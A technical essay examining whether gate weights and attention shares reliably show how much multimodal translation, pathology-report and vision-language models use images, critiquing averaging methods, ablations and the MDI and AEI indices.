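Wu and colleagues trained both models on 29,000 captions from Multi30K, a standard dataset, to translate from English into German and French. They then averaged the gates over all words and features in each test set.

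Across three test sets and two languages, the mean gate value ranged from 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ to 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the first model, and from 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ in the retrieval model. Because a small mean doesn't rule out a few large values, the researchers also looked for gates above 10⁻¹⁰ and found none in any test set.

This check was hardly necessary for the smallest means. Gates can't be negative, so no single gate can exceed their sum. A thousand captions of 15 tokens each would have about 2 million gates. If their mean is 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, no gate can exceed about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. The check is more useful for the retrieval model's highest mean, where one gate could still be about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

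A moderate mean, such as the kidney classifier's 0.12, gives no such guarantee. The size of the features also matters much less when the gate is near zero. With a gate below 10⁻¹⁰, an image feature as large as the text feature it is added to changes the sum by less than one part in ten billion. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding removes the change. Image features would have to be hundreds of times larger than text features to alter the last digit.

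The gates are therefore good evidence that these trained models ignore the image when they translate complete captions. This conclusion depends on the gate being the only route for image information, so it would not apply to a model like Wang and Shang's film classifier, whose streams mix before the gate.

Wu and colleagues don't interpret the gate weights of UVR-NMT, an older retrieval model, in the same way. They call them "meaningless" because the model's image vector was an order of magnitude smaller than its text vector. If the text vector has length 1 and the image vector length 0.1, a gate of 0.9 on every feature adds a vector of length 0.09. A reader who saw only the 0.9 would think that the image dominated. The same caution applies to the gates in Wu and colleagues' own models whenever they are not close to zero, and the paper does not report those models' vector sizes.

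### An effect during training

Gates measured after training don't show how much the model used the image earlier in training. In the first model, the mean gate began above 0.5, fell to about 0.48 after one pass through the training data, and then sank gradually to roughly zero. Wu and colleagues think the model relied heavily on images at first, while its text encoder was still untrained. The starting value is weak evidence for that, because a sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of zero and an untrained gate usually starts near there. But the image vectors were part of the sum for some of the training, so they could have influenced what the rest of the network learned.

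The translation scores are consistent with such an influence. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. On the 2016 German test set, the gated model scored 41.96 and a text-only model of similar size scored 41.02, even though the gates were shut at test time. But on a harder set of captions with ambiguous verbs, where an image ought to help most, the gated model scored lower than the text-only model, 29.04 to 29.88.

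To test whether the content of the images mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced the ResNet features with random numbers in the gated model and two older designs. They averaged three runs of each experiment. Three designs, three test sets and two languages gave 18 comparisons with the text-only model. The models with real images beat it in 14 and the models with noise beat it in 13. Compared directly, the models with real images beat those with noise 10 times and lost 8 times.

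Wu and colleagues infer that the image acts as regularisation, meaning anything in training that stops a network from fitting a small dataset too closely. Weight decay, a common regulariser that keeps a network's parameters small, gave the text-only model scores comparable to or better than those of the models with images. The pattern recurred on VaTex, a set of video captions translated from English into Chinese:

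| Model on VaTex | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Text only | 35.82 |
| Text only, with weight decay | 36.32 |
| Gated model, real video | 36.06 |
| Gated model, noise | 36.01 |

The explanation is plausible, and the gated model's parameters were slightly smaller overall than the text-only model's, as expected from regularisation. But the explanation is less well supported than the finding about closed gates. Many of the differences are a few tenths of a BLEU point, the 18 comparisons reuse the same models, and two changes to training can produce similar gains for different reasons.

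### Useful images and noise in masked captions

The gates opened when Wu and colleagues took away part of the text. They masked every word that occurs more than 30 times in Multi30K, apart from function words such as "the", which hid about 45% of the tokens. Then they trained the models again, with real image features and with noise, and tested them on German:

| Model | Image features | BLEU | Gain over text only | Mean gate |
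|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | none | 11.39 | | |
| Gated model | real | 14.79 | 3.40 | 0.047 |
| Gated model | noise | 11.40 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Retrieval model | real | 16.67 | 5.28 | 0.011 |
| Retrieval model | noise | 12.08 | 0.69 | 0.010 |

Wu and colleagues point out that the gates are much larger than with complete captions, and take this as further evidence that models need images when the text is insufficient. The BLEU scores support this conclusion, but the mean gates support it less well, because the gates opened for noise too. In the gated model, the mean gate for noise was about two thirds of that for real images, yet noise brought almost none of the gain. In the retrieval model, the mean gates for noise and real images differ by only 0.001, while the gains differ by 4.59 points.

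The mean gate is an even worse guide when comparing the two models. The retrieval model gained more from its images than the gated model did, although its mean gate was less than a quarter as large. Its mean gate for useful images, 0.011, is lower than the gated model's for noise, 0.032. Over the four rows with image features, the rank correlation between mean gate and BLEU is exactly zero.

Differences in feature size could explain this. The retrieval model keeps the largest value of each feature across five images, which tends to make the features larger and could offset its smaller gates. Where the gates open could also matter. If the gated model opened its gates only at the masked 45% of tokens, their mean there would be about 0.10. The gates for noise might instead be spread evenly over the caption. Wu and colleagues report neither feature sizes nor gate values by word.

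The two models may not have had equally useful images, either. The gated model always had the correct image, whereas the retriever's top five included it for 39.6% of captions in a validation test. The retrieval model still got a higher BLEU score. The paper does not specify whether the retriever searched with the masked caption or the complete one. If it used the complete caption, its choice of images could have given the model clues about the hidden words. Such clues would help to explain the higher score, but the mean gate would not have shown them.

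### Libovický's objection

Wu and colleagues extend their conclusion to other translation models, suggesting that images help mainly as regularisation when the captions are complete. Jindřich Libovický, in *Machine Translation Weekly 82* (2021), objected that the result holds only for the model they chose. Libovický argues that one vector for a whole photograph is a weak representation, and that a network with a strong signal from the text will not learn to use a weak one from the image. Libovický adds that the models that do react to a wrong image use more detailed features, such as separate vectors for regions or detected objects.

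The second part of the objection concerns averaging. Libovický and Helcl (2017), in *Attention Strategies for Multi-Source Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, had built a model that weights the modalities separately for every word it writes. For output word i, it first uses attention to form one vector from the caption and one from the image regions. A second attention step then combines them:

c(i) = β(i, text) · U(text) · c(i, text) + β(i, image) · U(image) · c(i, image)

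The β weights come from a softmax, and the U matrices project both vectors into a common space. Libovický's heatmaps of these weights show the model attending almost entirely to the caption for most words, and partly to the image when it writes nouns. Averaging the weights over a translation would mostly hide that pattern. If the image's weight were 0.3 for two nouns in a twelve-word translation and zero elsewhere, the mean would be 0.05. Libovický compares this to translating whole documents, where the surrounding text changes the right translation in only a few places. Current models' attention to the image also varies as they write an answer.

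The heatmaps are good evidence of where the weight went, but weaker evidence that the image improved the nouns. The best multimodal version in the 2017 paper scored 32.1 BLEU, and the text-only baseline scored 33.0. The paper's heatmap also includes a third option, a "sentinel" that lets the decoder draw on its own state. No version that combined the sentinel with this two-step attention scored above 28.1. In an earlier post, *Machine Translation Weekly 6* (2019), Libovický acknowledged that translation quality had never clearly shown that the models used the images, although the attention weights suggested they did. Removing the image only while the model writes nouns would directly test whether the image improves them.

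Wu and colleagues' evidence shows that averaging did not hide gates opening for nouns, at least in their own model with complete captions, because no gate exceeded 10⁻¹⁰. Averaging remains a problem for the masked captions, where means of 0.047 and 0.011 could hide large differences between words.

The paper's evidence only partly addresses the point about weak features. The ResNet vector that the model ignored with complete captions raised BLEU by 3.40 points with masked ones, so it did contain usable information. But a better representation might have been useful even with the full text, and the paper did not try one.

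### Stronger image features

Li, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *On Vision Features in Multimodal Machine Translation*, did try one. They replaced ResNet with vision transformers (ViT), which represent an image as a sequence of patches, and added a version in which each word attends to the patches before the gate. They tested these models on complete captions, on captions with colour words masked, and on captions with up to four nouns masked. In the last test they also supplied wrong images. These are the results for German on the 2016 test set, where Li and colleagues used more than one size of ViT:

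| Model | Complete captions, BLEU | Masked colours, accuracy | Masked nouns, BLEU | Masked nouns with wrong image, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.02 | 25.9% | 21.64 | |
| Gate, ResNet | 41.96 | 27.2% | 21.74 | 20.79 |
| Gate, ViT | 41.55 | 35.1% | 25.30 | 16.66 |
| Patch attention and gate, ViT | 41.84 | 51.2% | 27.29 | 15.80 |

Libovický was right that ResNet features limited these models. When the text was masked, better features nearly doubled the accuracy on colours and made a wrong image much more harmful, so the models were relying on what the image contained. With complete captions, the better features made no clear difference. Most Multi30K captions seem to leave little for an image to add, however well the model represents it.

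Li and colleagues do not report gate values for their patch-attention design, but Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) report them for the same design in *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT*. They added it to a translation model already trained on 49.6 million sentence pairs. They translated English captions into Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam, and damaged the English text by dropping letters and articles. The mean gate was 0.000781 with the right images and 0.000780 with random ones. They conclude that the model gives the image "almost negligible weight" and that images act mainly as regularisation.

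These gates are small on average, but unlike a mean of 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, their means don't rule out a few open gates. If one gate in 1,280 were fully open and the rest were closed, the mean would be only 0.00078. An ablation gives better evidence. Removing the image at test time changed the average BLEU score from 43.05 to 43.07 on the ordinary test set, and from 36.79 to 36.51 on a set with potentially ambiguous words. Features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, also gave no clear gain over the text-only model.

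Even so, the image apparently did change individual translations. Gain and colleagues asked annotators to compare translations of 50 Multi30K captions made with the right image and with a random one. For Hindi, the annotators preferred the right image's translation in 16 cases and the random image's in 19, and saw similar quality in the remaining 15. For Bengali, the counts were 12, 13 and 25. The right image was no better than a random one on average, but the two translations would have been identical if the image had no effect on the output. The translations were poor overall, and the paper gives no gate values for these captions.

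### Image use in recent translation models

Large vision-language models have since taken over much of this work, and recent studies mostly remove or swap the image instead of reading gate weights. *Memory Reviving, Continuing Learning and Beyond* (2025) still finds that images can act as noise in models with a separate text encoder. But models built on Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3.2 did worse on CoMMuTE, a test set of ambiguous sentences, when they translated without the image.

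The clearest account of where images help comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*. They sorted English sentences by whether a translator into Chinese would need the picture. "He sat on the bank of the river" contains an ambiguous word that the sentence itself explains, whereas "He is holding a bat" could refer to an animal or to sports equipment. They then translated 344 test sentences using Qwen3.5-9B, with and without the image, and scored the results with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality:

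| Sentences | Number | Text only | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 104 | 89.19 | 89.51 | 0.32 |
| Ambiguity resolved by the text | 78 | 87.31 | 87.45 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguity that needs the image | 162 | 82.79 | 86.85 | 4.06 |
| All | 344 | 85.75 | 87.79 | 2.04 |

Nearly all of the benefit falls on sentences that need the image, so the average gain of 2.04 depends heavily on their share of the test set. If they made up 5% of the sentences instead of 47%, the same gains would average about 0.4, and a reader might conclude that the model hardly uses images. The image also made some translations worse. When Wang and colleagues used it only for sentences where it had raised the score, COMET rose to 88.93, higher than when they used it for every sentence. Some of that increase is luck, because they chose the better translation after scoring both.

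Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026), in *VIDA*, tested larger models on captions selected because the text alone leaves them ambiguous. They used a trained language model to judge whether each translation resolved every marked ambiguity:

| Model | Right image | No image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.5% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 44.5% | 36.2% | 34.4% |

Both models clearly use the image, since they do worse when it is replaced with a random one. Even with the right image, they fail on more than half of the captions, so the problem can't only be that models ignore images when the text makes them redundant. The benefit may not extend to other kinds of text. *ImgMT* (2026) reports that Guerra and Khrapunova found that relevant images helped on CoMMuTE but did not consistently help with technical documents and their figures.

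## Pathology reports: gates averaged over words, heads and features

An average over a whole translation can hide the few words for which the model uses the image, and in a pathology report those words may be the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues built SCOUT, a model that writes pathology reports from microscope scans of tissue. Its gates can change at every word, but they average them into three numbers per report, one for each of the model's streams.

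Their gate analysis uses the REG 2025 dataset, which pairs about 10,500 scans from five countries with reports that follow one template (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*). Each report gives the organ, the procedure, the type of abnormality and, where applicable, its grade. SCOUT's training set has 5,924 of these cases and its test set has 741.

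### Three streams made from the same patches

A tissue scan is too large to process whole, so software cuts it into patches of 512 by 512 pixels. SCOUT's three streams start from three pretrained networks. CONCHv1.5 turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. TITAN combines those patch vectors into one vector for the whole slide. GECKO (Kapse, Pati and colleagues, 2025) supplies scores for diagnostic concepts, such as fused glands or enlarged nuclei. It computes the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and a written description of each concept, then combines the scores of the most relevant patches.

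All three streams therefore describe the same image. The concept list adds outside knowledge, because a language model proposed the concepts and experts revised them. But SCOUT receives no second measurement of the patient, such as a genetic test.

The encoder ties the streams together more closely. In each layer, it updates the patch vectors P and makes two altered copies of them, one for the slide stream and one for the concept stream:

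S = FiLM(P, s)

C = FiLM(P, c)

FiLM(P, z) = LayerNorm( P ∗ (1 + a · γ(z)) + β(z) )

In FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), the slide vector s or the concept vector c determines how much to scale (γ) and shift (β) each patch feature. The number a sets the strength of the scaling, and LayerNorm normalizes the result. Averaging S over all patches gives the next layer's slide vector, and averaging C gives its concept vector.

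The "slide stream" and "concept stream" that reach the decoder are therefore both full sets of modified patch vectors. If γ and β were zero, both would contain exactly the same information as the patch stream. The starting slide vector also combines two sources, TITAN's summary and an embedding from GECKO. Only the patch stream takes in no information from the other two streams. A gate of 0.3 on the concept stream is a weight on patches adjusted for concepts, and it doesn't show how much is due to the patches and how much to the adjustment.

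### One word through the gate

Suppose SCOUT has written "Uterine cervix, colposcopic biopsy;" and must choose the next word. Self-attention over the words so far produces a vector D, the decoder's text state. The decoder then uses D to attend to each stream F(m) separately. Leaving out normalisation, this gives

D(m) = D + CrossAttention(D, F(m)), for m = patch, slide, concept

A learned matrix projects each result to R(m) = W(m) · D(m). A small network reads D and all three attended vectors and computes a score z for every stream and feature. A softmax turns the scores into gates:

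α(t, h, m, r) = exp( z(t, h, m, r) / τ ) ÷ Σ exp( z(t, h, m′, r) / τ ) over the three streams m′

fused(t, h, r) = Σ α(t, h, m, r) · R(m, t, h, r) over the three streams m

Here t is the token, h the fusion head and r the feature within that head. The learned temperature τ controls how sharply the gates favour the highest score. With 768 features and three streams, each token has 2,304 gate values in each decoder layer. The decoder joins the heads, projects the result and passes it on. After the last layer, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

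The text state D in the first formula makes the gates harder to interpret because all three attended vectors contain it. If the three matrices W(m) were equal, D would pass through at full strength whatever the gate values, because the gates sum to 1. Since the matrices can differ, the gates may partly be weighting three versions of the same text information. The text has no gate of its own, so the three-way split gives it no share. In a templated report, the preceding words may be enough to predict "biopsy" after "colposcopic", so a high patch gate at "biopsy" wouldn't show that the patches supplied the word.

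### The averages and the heat maps

For each report, Singh and colleagues average the gates from the last decoder layer:

mean gate(m) = 1 / (T · H · K) × Σ α(t, h, m, r) over all t, h and r

T is the number of generated tokens, H the number of fusion heads and K the number of features per head. On the REG 2025 test set, the results were:

| Stream | Range of mean gates |
|---|---|
| Patch | 0.5 to 0.6 |
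| Concept | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| Slide | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Equal gates would give each stream 0.33. Singh and colleagues conclude that the decoder "did not collapse onto a single representation stream". This correctly describes the last layer's weights, but it is weaker evidence that SCOUT needs all three streams, because the model could divide its weights among three nearly identical copies of the patches.

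The heat maps that accompany the gates come from a separate calculation. It averages the cross-attention weights A over tokens and attention heads but keeps the position i of each patch:

map(m, i) = average over generated tokens t and attention heads k of A(m, t, k, i)

The cross-attention weights within a stream sum to 1, so a map can show where that stream attended but not how much the stream mattered. A bright spot may also reflect information from elsewhere on the slide. Before the decoder attends to a patch, the encoder mixes it with other patches through self-attention, and with neighbours up to six positions away through convolutional filters. The three maps highlight different regions in the four cases that Singh and colleagues illustrate, so the streams are not identical in practice, but the maps don't show which differences affected the report.

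### What each averaging step removes

Averaging over features discards the covariance, discussed earlier, between the gates and the values they multiply. It also hides how the weight is distributed over the 768 features. As with the kidney tumour classifier, a low mean could come from a few fully open gates.

Averaging over heads removes less information here than it does for attention. A fusion head is a block of features, and each feature has its own gates. Averaging within each head and then across heads gives the same result as averaging over all 768 features at once. Averaging across heads still hides differences between blocks, which can matter because the next matrix may give one block much more weight than another.

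Averaging over tokens gives a comma as much weight as the word "carcinoma". Because the reports follow a template, many tokens name the organ or the procedure, and only a few state the diagnosis or grade. In longer reports, each diagnostic word also has a smaller share of the mean.

After these three steps, each report has one number per stream. The published ranges show how these numbers differ between reports, but not how much the gates vary within a report. The patch mean could be between 0.5 and 0.6 in every report even if the patch gates were close to 0 at some words and close to 1 at others.

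SCOUT computes gates in each of its four decoder layers, but the reported mean uses only those from the last layer. By then, the first three layers have already added patch, slide and concept information to D. If the concept gates were high in the first layer and near zero in the last, the concepts could still decide a word, but their reported mean would be low. Averaging over all four layers would include the early gates, but the values would not be comparable across layers, because each layer has its own projections and feature sizes.

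### A constructed example

The gates below are invented to show how a report's mean gate can mislead. The report is "Uterine cervix, colposcopic biopsy; high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion". It has ten tokens, counting the two punctuation marks and treating "high-grade" as one. For simplicity, each stream has a single gate per token.

| Token | Patch gate | Concept gate | Slide gate |
|---|---|---|---|
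| "high-grade" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Mean over the report | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Suppose the model must choose between "high-grade" and "low-grade". At full weight, the concept stream would push by +1 towards "high-grade", the patch stream by −1, and the slide stream by 0. With the gates in the first row, the net push is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70, so the model writes "high-grade". Removing the concept stream while keeping the other gates fixed leaves −0.10, so the model writes "low-grade" instead. The most important word in the report therefore depends on the concept stream, even though the patch stream's mean gate is about twice as large.

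Replacing the word's own gates with the means would give 0.28 − 0.55 = −0.27, which predicts the wrong word. All three means lie within the ranges that Singh and colleagues report, so the published averages are consistent with this pattern but don't confirm it.

Common scores for generated text don't give such words extra weight. BLEU-4, for example, counts matching sequences of up to four words. Changing "high-grade" to "low-grade" would lower this report's BLEU-4 from 1 to 0.66. Replacing "colposcopic" with another word would lower it by the same amount, because each error removes the same number of matches.

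Singh, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *PathReportEval*, give a real example in which a model described a high-grade lesion of the cervix as low-grade. The report still scored 0.43 on METEOR, another measure of word overlap; SCOUT's average METEOR on the dataset is 0.57. The same report scored −0.07 out of a maximum of 1 on their own measure, the Clinical Report Quality Score (CRQS), which compares diagnoses, grades and other clinical facts.

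Even a score designed for pathology can miss an important error. Lee and colleagues ranked the systems in their competition by a score that combined word overlap, clinical keywords and similarity of meaning. Three systems reported a tumour volume of 80% where the reference report gave 5%, and each still scored about 0.975 out of 1 for that report.

### How the entropy penalty shapes the gates

SCOUT's training also pushes the gates towards one stream at a time. Besides the usual loss for predicting the wrong word, it includes a penalty on the entropy of the gates:

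penalty = average over all gates of ( −Σ α(m) · log α(m) over the three streams )

total loss = word-prediction loss + λ · penalty

The penalty is largest, at 1.10, when the three streams have equal weight, and zero when one stream has all the weight. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength. Singh and colleagues introduced it to encourage selective gates that would be easier to interpret.

If every feature split its gate weights 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17 across patches, concepts and the slide stream, the penalty would be 0.99. If instead 55% of the features relied only on patches, 28% only on concepts and 17% only on the slide stream, the mean weights would be the same but the penalty would be zero. Training therefore favours the second arrangement when both predict words equally well. The stronger the penalty, the less the mean weights describe individual features.

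The penalty has more influence when streams share information, because the word-prediction loss then hardly favours one over another. The penalty tends to widen any small lead one gate has over the others. For gates of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, its gradient raises the first and lowers the other two, even if the lead came from random starting weights. Different streams can lead in different features, so the averages over all 768 features may still look balanced. This is another reason why the lack of collapse is weak evidence about whether the model needs each stream.

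The learned temperature τ can also change the means. Halving τ with the scores unchanged turns gates of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 into about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. Part of the patch stream's lead could therefore come from how sharp the gates are. Training SCOUT several times with λ set to zero would show how much the penalty matters, but the published ablations don't include this version.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used three text classification tasks to test whether sparse attention weights are easier to interpret. They found only a weak relationship between each input and the internal representation at the same position, and the sparse weights did not identify a small set of influential inputs. This result is relevant to SCOUT because its gates also weight internal representations.

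Sparsity can help when researchers combine it with causal analysis. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traced how features for the word "large" led a language model to predict "small". Five attention links carried 80% of the measured effect, whereas the same analysis of a model with dense attention produced a much more complicated circuit. The researchers read the weights and also measured effects on the prediction. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of SCOUT's gates.

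### What the ablations show

Singh and colleagues trained reduced versions of SCOUT and tested them on REG 2025. The scores here run from 0 to 1:

| Version | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 0.7281 | 0.5334 |
| All three streams, concatenated | 0.7554 | 0.5551 |
| All three streams with FiLM, concatenated | 0.7614 | 0.5511 |
| All three streams with FiLM and gates | 0.7797 | 0.5677 |

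The patches-only model reaches 93% of the full model's BLEU-4, while the patch stream has only 50 to 60% of the gate weight in the full model. These figures are compatible because the patches-only model could learn during training to work without the other streams, and even a weak model gets many words right on templated reports.

Adding the slide and concept information together raises BLEU-4 by 0.0273. No version adds only one of them, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The fair baseline for the gates is the version with FiLM and concatenation, and the gates add 0.0183 to its score.

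Singh and colleagues infer from that gain that the importance of the streams varies from word to word and that fixed fusion can't capture this. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate variation between words. Concatenation also adapts to each word, because cross-attention produces new vectors for each one. The gated version adds a network for computing the gates, multiplies features by its output and trains with the entropy penalty. Any of these could improve the score even if each feature's gates stayed the same throughout a report. A more direct test would be to replace each feature's gates with their average over words, as the prostate study did with averages over patients, and check whether the reports became worse.

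The gain is also small compared with the effect of other choices. In *PathReportEval*, changing the network that supplies the patch features moved BLEU-4 by 0.015 to 0.033, depending on the report-writing model. With CONCHv1.5 features, SCOUT scored 0.7645, below the 0.7802 scored by HistGen, a competing model without SCOUT's three-way gates. SCOUT also had the lowest CRQS of the four models tested with these features.

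The two papers also name different networks for the same SCOUT scores, with no explanation. The SCOUT paper attributes its BLEU-4 of 0.7797 to CONCHv1.5 features, but *PathReportEval* lists that score, and five others identical to four decimal places, under H-Optimus-1. At least one paper probably names the wrong network. If the full model used H-Optimus-1 and the reduced versions used CONCHv1.5, some of the apparent gain from gating would come from better patch features. *PathReportEval* gives SCOUT 0.7645 with CONCHv1.5, only 0.0031 above the version with FiLM and concatenation.

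### Tests of a single stream

Singh and colleagues refuse to treat either the gates or the heat maps as causal explanations. They write that a high weight does not establish that a region or stream "caused a particular diagnostic statement". They call for experiments that change the streams and check whether specific findings in the report change too. Elsewhere their wording is less careful, and they describe the patch stream as having the largest average "contribution".

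The paper reports no test that removes just one stream, in either the main text or the appendix. An earlier version describes a model with patch and slide features but without concepts, yet its results table doesn't include that model.

Because the streams overlap, "removing the concepts" could mean at least three different experiments. Swapping one patient's GECKO scores for another's would test whether SCOUT uses patient-specific concept information, though GECKO's embedding in the slide stream would need to be swapped too. Setting R(concept) to zero at the gate would remove the concepts together with the modified patches and the copy of the text state in that stream. Training a new model without GECKO would test whether the other streams can make up for its absence. The first experiment comes closest to testing whether the concepts affected the diagnosis, and it should measure the probability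 of the diagnostic word as well as the score for the whole report.

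## Text and non-text attention shares in multimodal language models

Most multimodal language models put image, video or audio tokens into the same sequence as the words of the question and have no gates like SCOUT's, so researchers compare the modalities by attention share or per-token attention.

*When Language Overrules* uses per-token attention to compare text with images, video, audio, time series and graphs, and concludes that models depend heavily on text and underuse the other modalities. It first appeared in August 2025, and a November 2026 revision added experiments that help test this conclusion.

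### Two indices of text dominance

In outline, the averaging works like this:

1. For one example, average the generated tokens' attention weights over heads.
2. Add up the weights on the text tokens T and on the non-text tokens O. This gives the attention shares A(T) and A(O), which sum to 1.
3. Divide each share by its number of tokens, |T| or |O|, and compare the results.
4. Average over examples, separately for the first two, middle two and last two layers.

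The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the ratio from the third step:

MDI = ( A(T) / |T| ) ÷ ( A(O) / |O| )

An MDI of 10 means that the average text token gets ten times as much attention as the average non-text token. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) compares text's share of the attention with its share of the tokens:

AEI = A(T) ÷ ( |T| / (|T| + |O|) )

Both indices equal 1 when text and non-text tokens get the same attention on average. Because A(T) can't exceed 1, the AEI's maximum depends on text's share of the tokens. It is 2 when text makes up half the tokens and 100 when text makes up 1%. An AEI of 2 could therefore mean that text gets all the attention in one model and 2% of it in another.

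Rearranging the first formula shows what drives the MDI:

MDI = ( A(T) / A(O) ) × ( |O| / |T| )

A large MDI can come from either factor. The first describes how the model divides its attention. The second is a ratio of token counts, which depends on the length of the question and how finely the model splits the image or video.

### Total attention and attention per token

VideoLLaMA3-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, has an MDI of 157.53 in its last layers, which looks like overwhelming dominance by text. Yet the video receives 50.9% of the attention. The verdict depends on the denominator here, and the same thing happens with images and graphs:

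| Model and input | Text's share of attention | Other input's share | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 49.1% | 50.9% | 157.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 45.6% | 54.4% | 33.10 |
| GraphGPT, graphs | 86% | 14% | 0.20 |

In the first two rows, the non-text input gets slightly more of the total attention, but each text token gets far more than each non-text token. In the graph model, text gets most of the total, but the graph gets more attention per token, as measured by the MDI, because it has so few tokens.

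Neither measure is wrong, but an MDI of 157.53 does not show that the model attends mostly to text, or that it relies on text 157 times as much. *OPD-V* (2026) uses the ratio of total visual to total textual attention, summed over the whole answer, without dividing by token counts. With VideoLLaMA3's average shares, such a ratio would be about 1.04 in favour of the video.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. The 2025 version of *When Language Overrules* compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose late-layer MDI is 17.37, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at about 33.1, and suggests that Qwen's deeper fusion of image and text can amplify text dominance. But Qwen has 3,584 non-text tokens on average, while LLaVA turns an image into 576, according to *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Solving the two index definitions together for LLaVA's late layers gives text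 roughly 80% of total attention, compared with 45.6% for Qwen, which makes LLaVA the more text-heavy model by that measure.

The paper also reports that Qwen's AEI falls from 14.24 in the early layers to 1.42 in the late ones, and treats this as a trade-off for deeper fusion. But the late-layer AEI should be about 14.24, because text makes up 118.6 of about 3,703 tokens (3.2%) and gets 45.6% of the attention. The early and late values may be swapped.

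Image resolution creates the same problem within a single model. *Diagnosing the Curse*, by He, Liao and colleagues, tests Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 to 896 pixels on a side. The largest have 64 times the area of the smallest, and the number of image tokens grows roughly in proportion. If the attention shares stayed constant, the MDI would rise about 64-fold just from the higher resolution. The paper calls the resulting text dominance spurious. Its alternative compares examples with similar token counts and gives more weight to layers associated with correct answers. Matching token counts removes much of the distortion, but the result still measures attention.

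### The order of averaging

The Qwen figures reveal another difficulty. Dividing the late-layer shares by the mean token counts gives

(0.456 / 118.6) ÷ (0.544 / 3,584) ≈ 25

but the reported MDI is 33.10. The difference arises because the average of a set of ratios is generally not the ratio of the averages.

Suppose a model is asked two questions, one of 20 tokens and one of 200, each about an image of 1,000 tokens, and its attention divides equally between text and image both times. The MDIs are 50 and 5, which average 27.5. Calculating the MDI from the mean question length of 110 tokens gives only 9.1. The average of 27.5 is higher because short questions produce very large ratios.

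Averaging ratios also favours whichever modality is in the numerator. An example with an MDI of 4 favours text as strongly as one with an MDI of 0.25 favours the image, but their mean is 2.125, which favours text. With image attention in the numerator, the mean would also be 2.125, but it would favour the image. The geometric mean would be 1 either way, favouring neither modality.

In both calculations for Qwen, text tokens get more attention on average, so the order changes the size of the effect but not its direction. The order could change the direction too when the MDI is near 1, but it can't explain every discrepancy. For Kimi-VL, another vision-language model, the paper reports an MDI of 28.39, while its appendix points to about 2.8. The two values differ by a factor of almost exactly ten, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

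### Which tokens count as text

The paper doesn't specify whether "text" includes the start-of-sequence token or the system prompt, the general instructions placed before the user's question. On the same video benchmark, text averages 15.2 tokens for one model and 33.8 for another. Differences in how models split words into tokens seldom double the length of a short question, so the researchers may have counted chat formatting or prompt tokens for one model and not for the other.

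Text's share of attention can depend heavily on whether the system prompt is counted. Chen and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention on 1,000 image-text pairs and kept the system prompt separate from the user's question. After the second layer, the system prompt received 85% of all attention, which per token was 472 times as much as the image received. The image, the question and the answer so far shared the other 15%. If the image had 8% and the other text 7%, text's share would be 92% with the system prompt included, but 47% of the remaining attention with it excluded.

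Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather information about the image into a few "anchor" tokens, and that later layers attend to those instead of the image tokens. This can't explain the attention to the system prompt, which comes before both the image and the user's question. Tokens in this model can attend only to earlier ones, so the system prompt's vectors contain no information from either. Much of the "text" attention in such a model may go to attention sinks.

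*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) supports this explanation. Text received over 90% of the attention in the models it examined, but most of that went to special tokens with little content, not the question. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the image with noise or removed it, so the attention share is weak evidence of whether the model was using the image.

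### Repeating graph tokens

*When Language Overrules* attributes text dominance partly to "attention dilution", in which attention is spread over the many redundant tokens in images and other non-text inputs, leaving little for each. To test this, the researchers repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times. In GraphGPT, a language model that answers questions about networks of linked items, the MDI rose from 0.20 to 1.35, which they describe as a shift in dominance from the graph to the text.

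The graph's share of total attention rose from 14% to about 19%, even though the MDI also rose. Ten times as many graph tokens would multiply every example's MDI by ten if the shares stayed fixed. The MDI rose by a factor of only 6.75, so the ratio of text attention to graph attention must have fallen by about a third, from 6.1 to roughly 4.1.

The softmax provides a useful comparison. If every copy of a graph token kept the original's score, each would get the same weight relative to a text token as before. The MDI would stay at 0.20, and the graph's total share would jump:

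| Condition | MDI | Graph's share |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph tokens | 0.20 | 14% |
| Tenfold tokens, if the raw scores stayed the same | 0.20 | 62% |
| Tenfold tokens, if the total share stayed the same | 2.00 | 14% |
| Tenfold tokens, as reported | 1.35 | about 19% |

The result is much closer to the third row than to the second. More tokens alone don't force the MDI up, so the raw scores of the graph tokens must have fallen relative to those of the text. That supports the dilution account as a description of attention per token, but it does not show that the graph became less important. It would be sensible for a model to give ten identical copies together about as much attention as one original.

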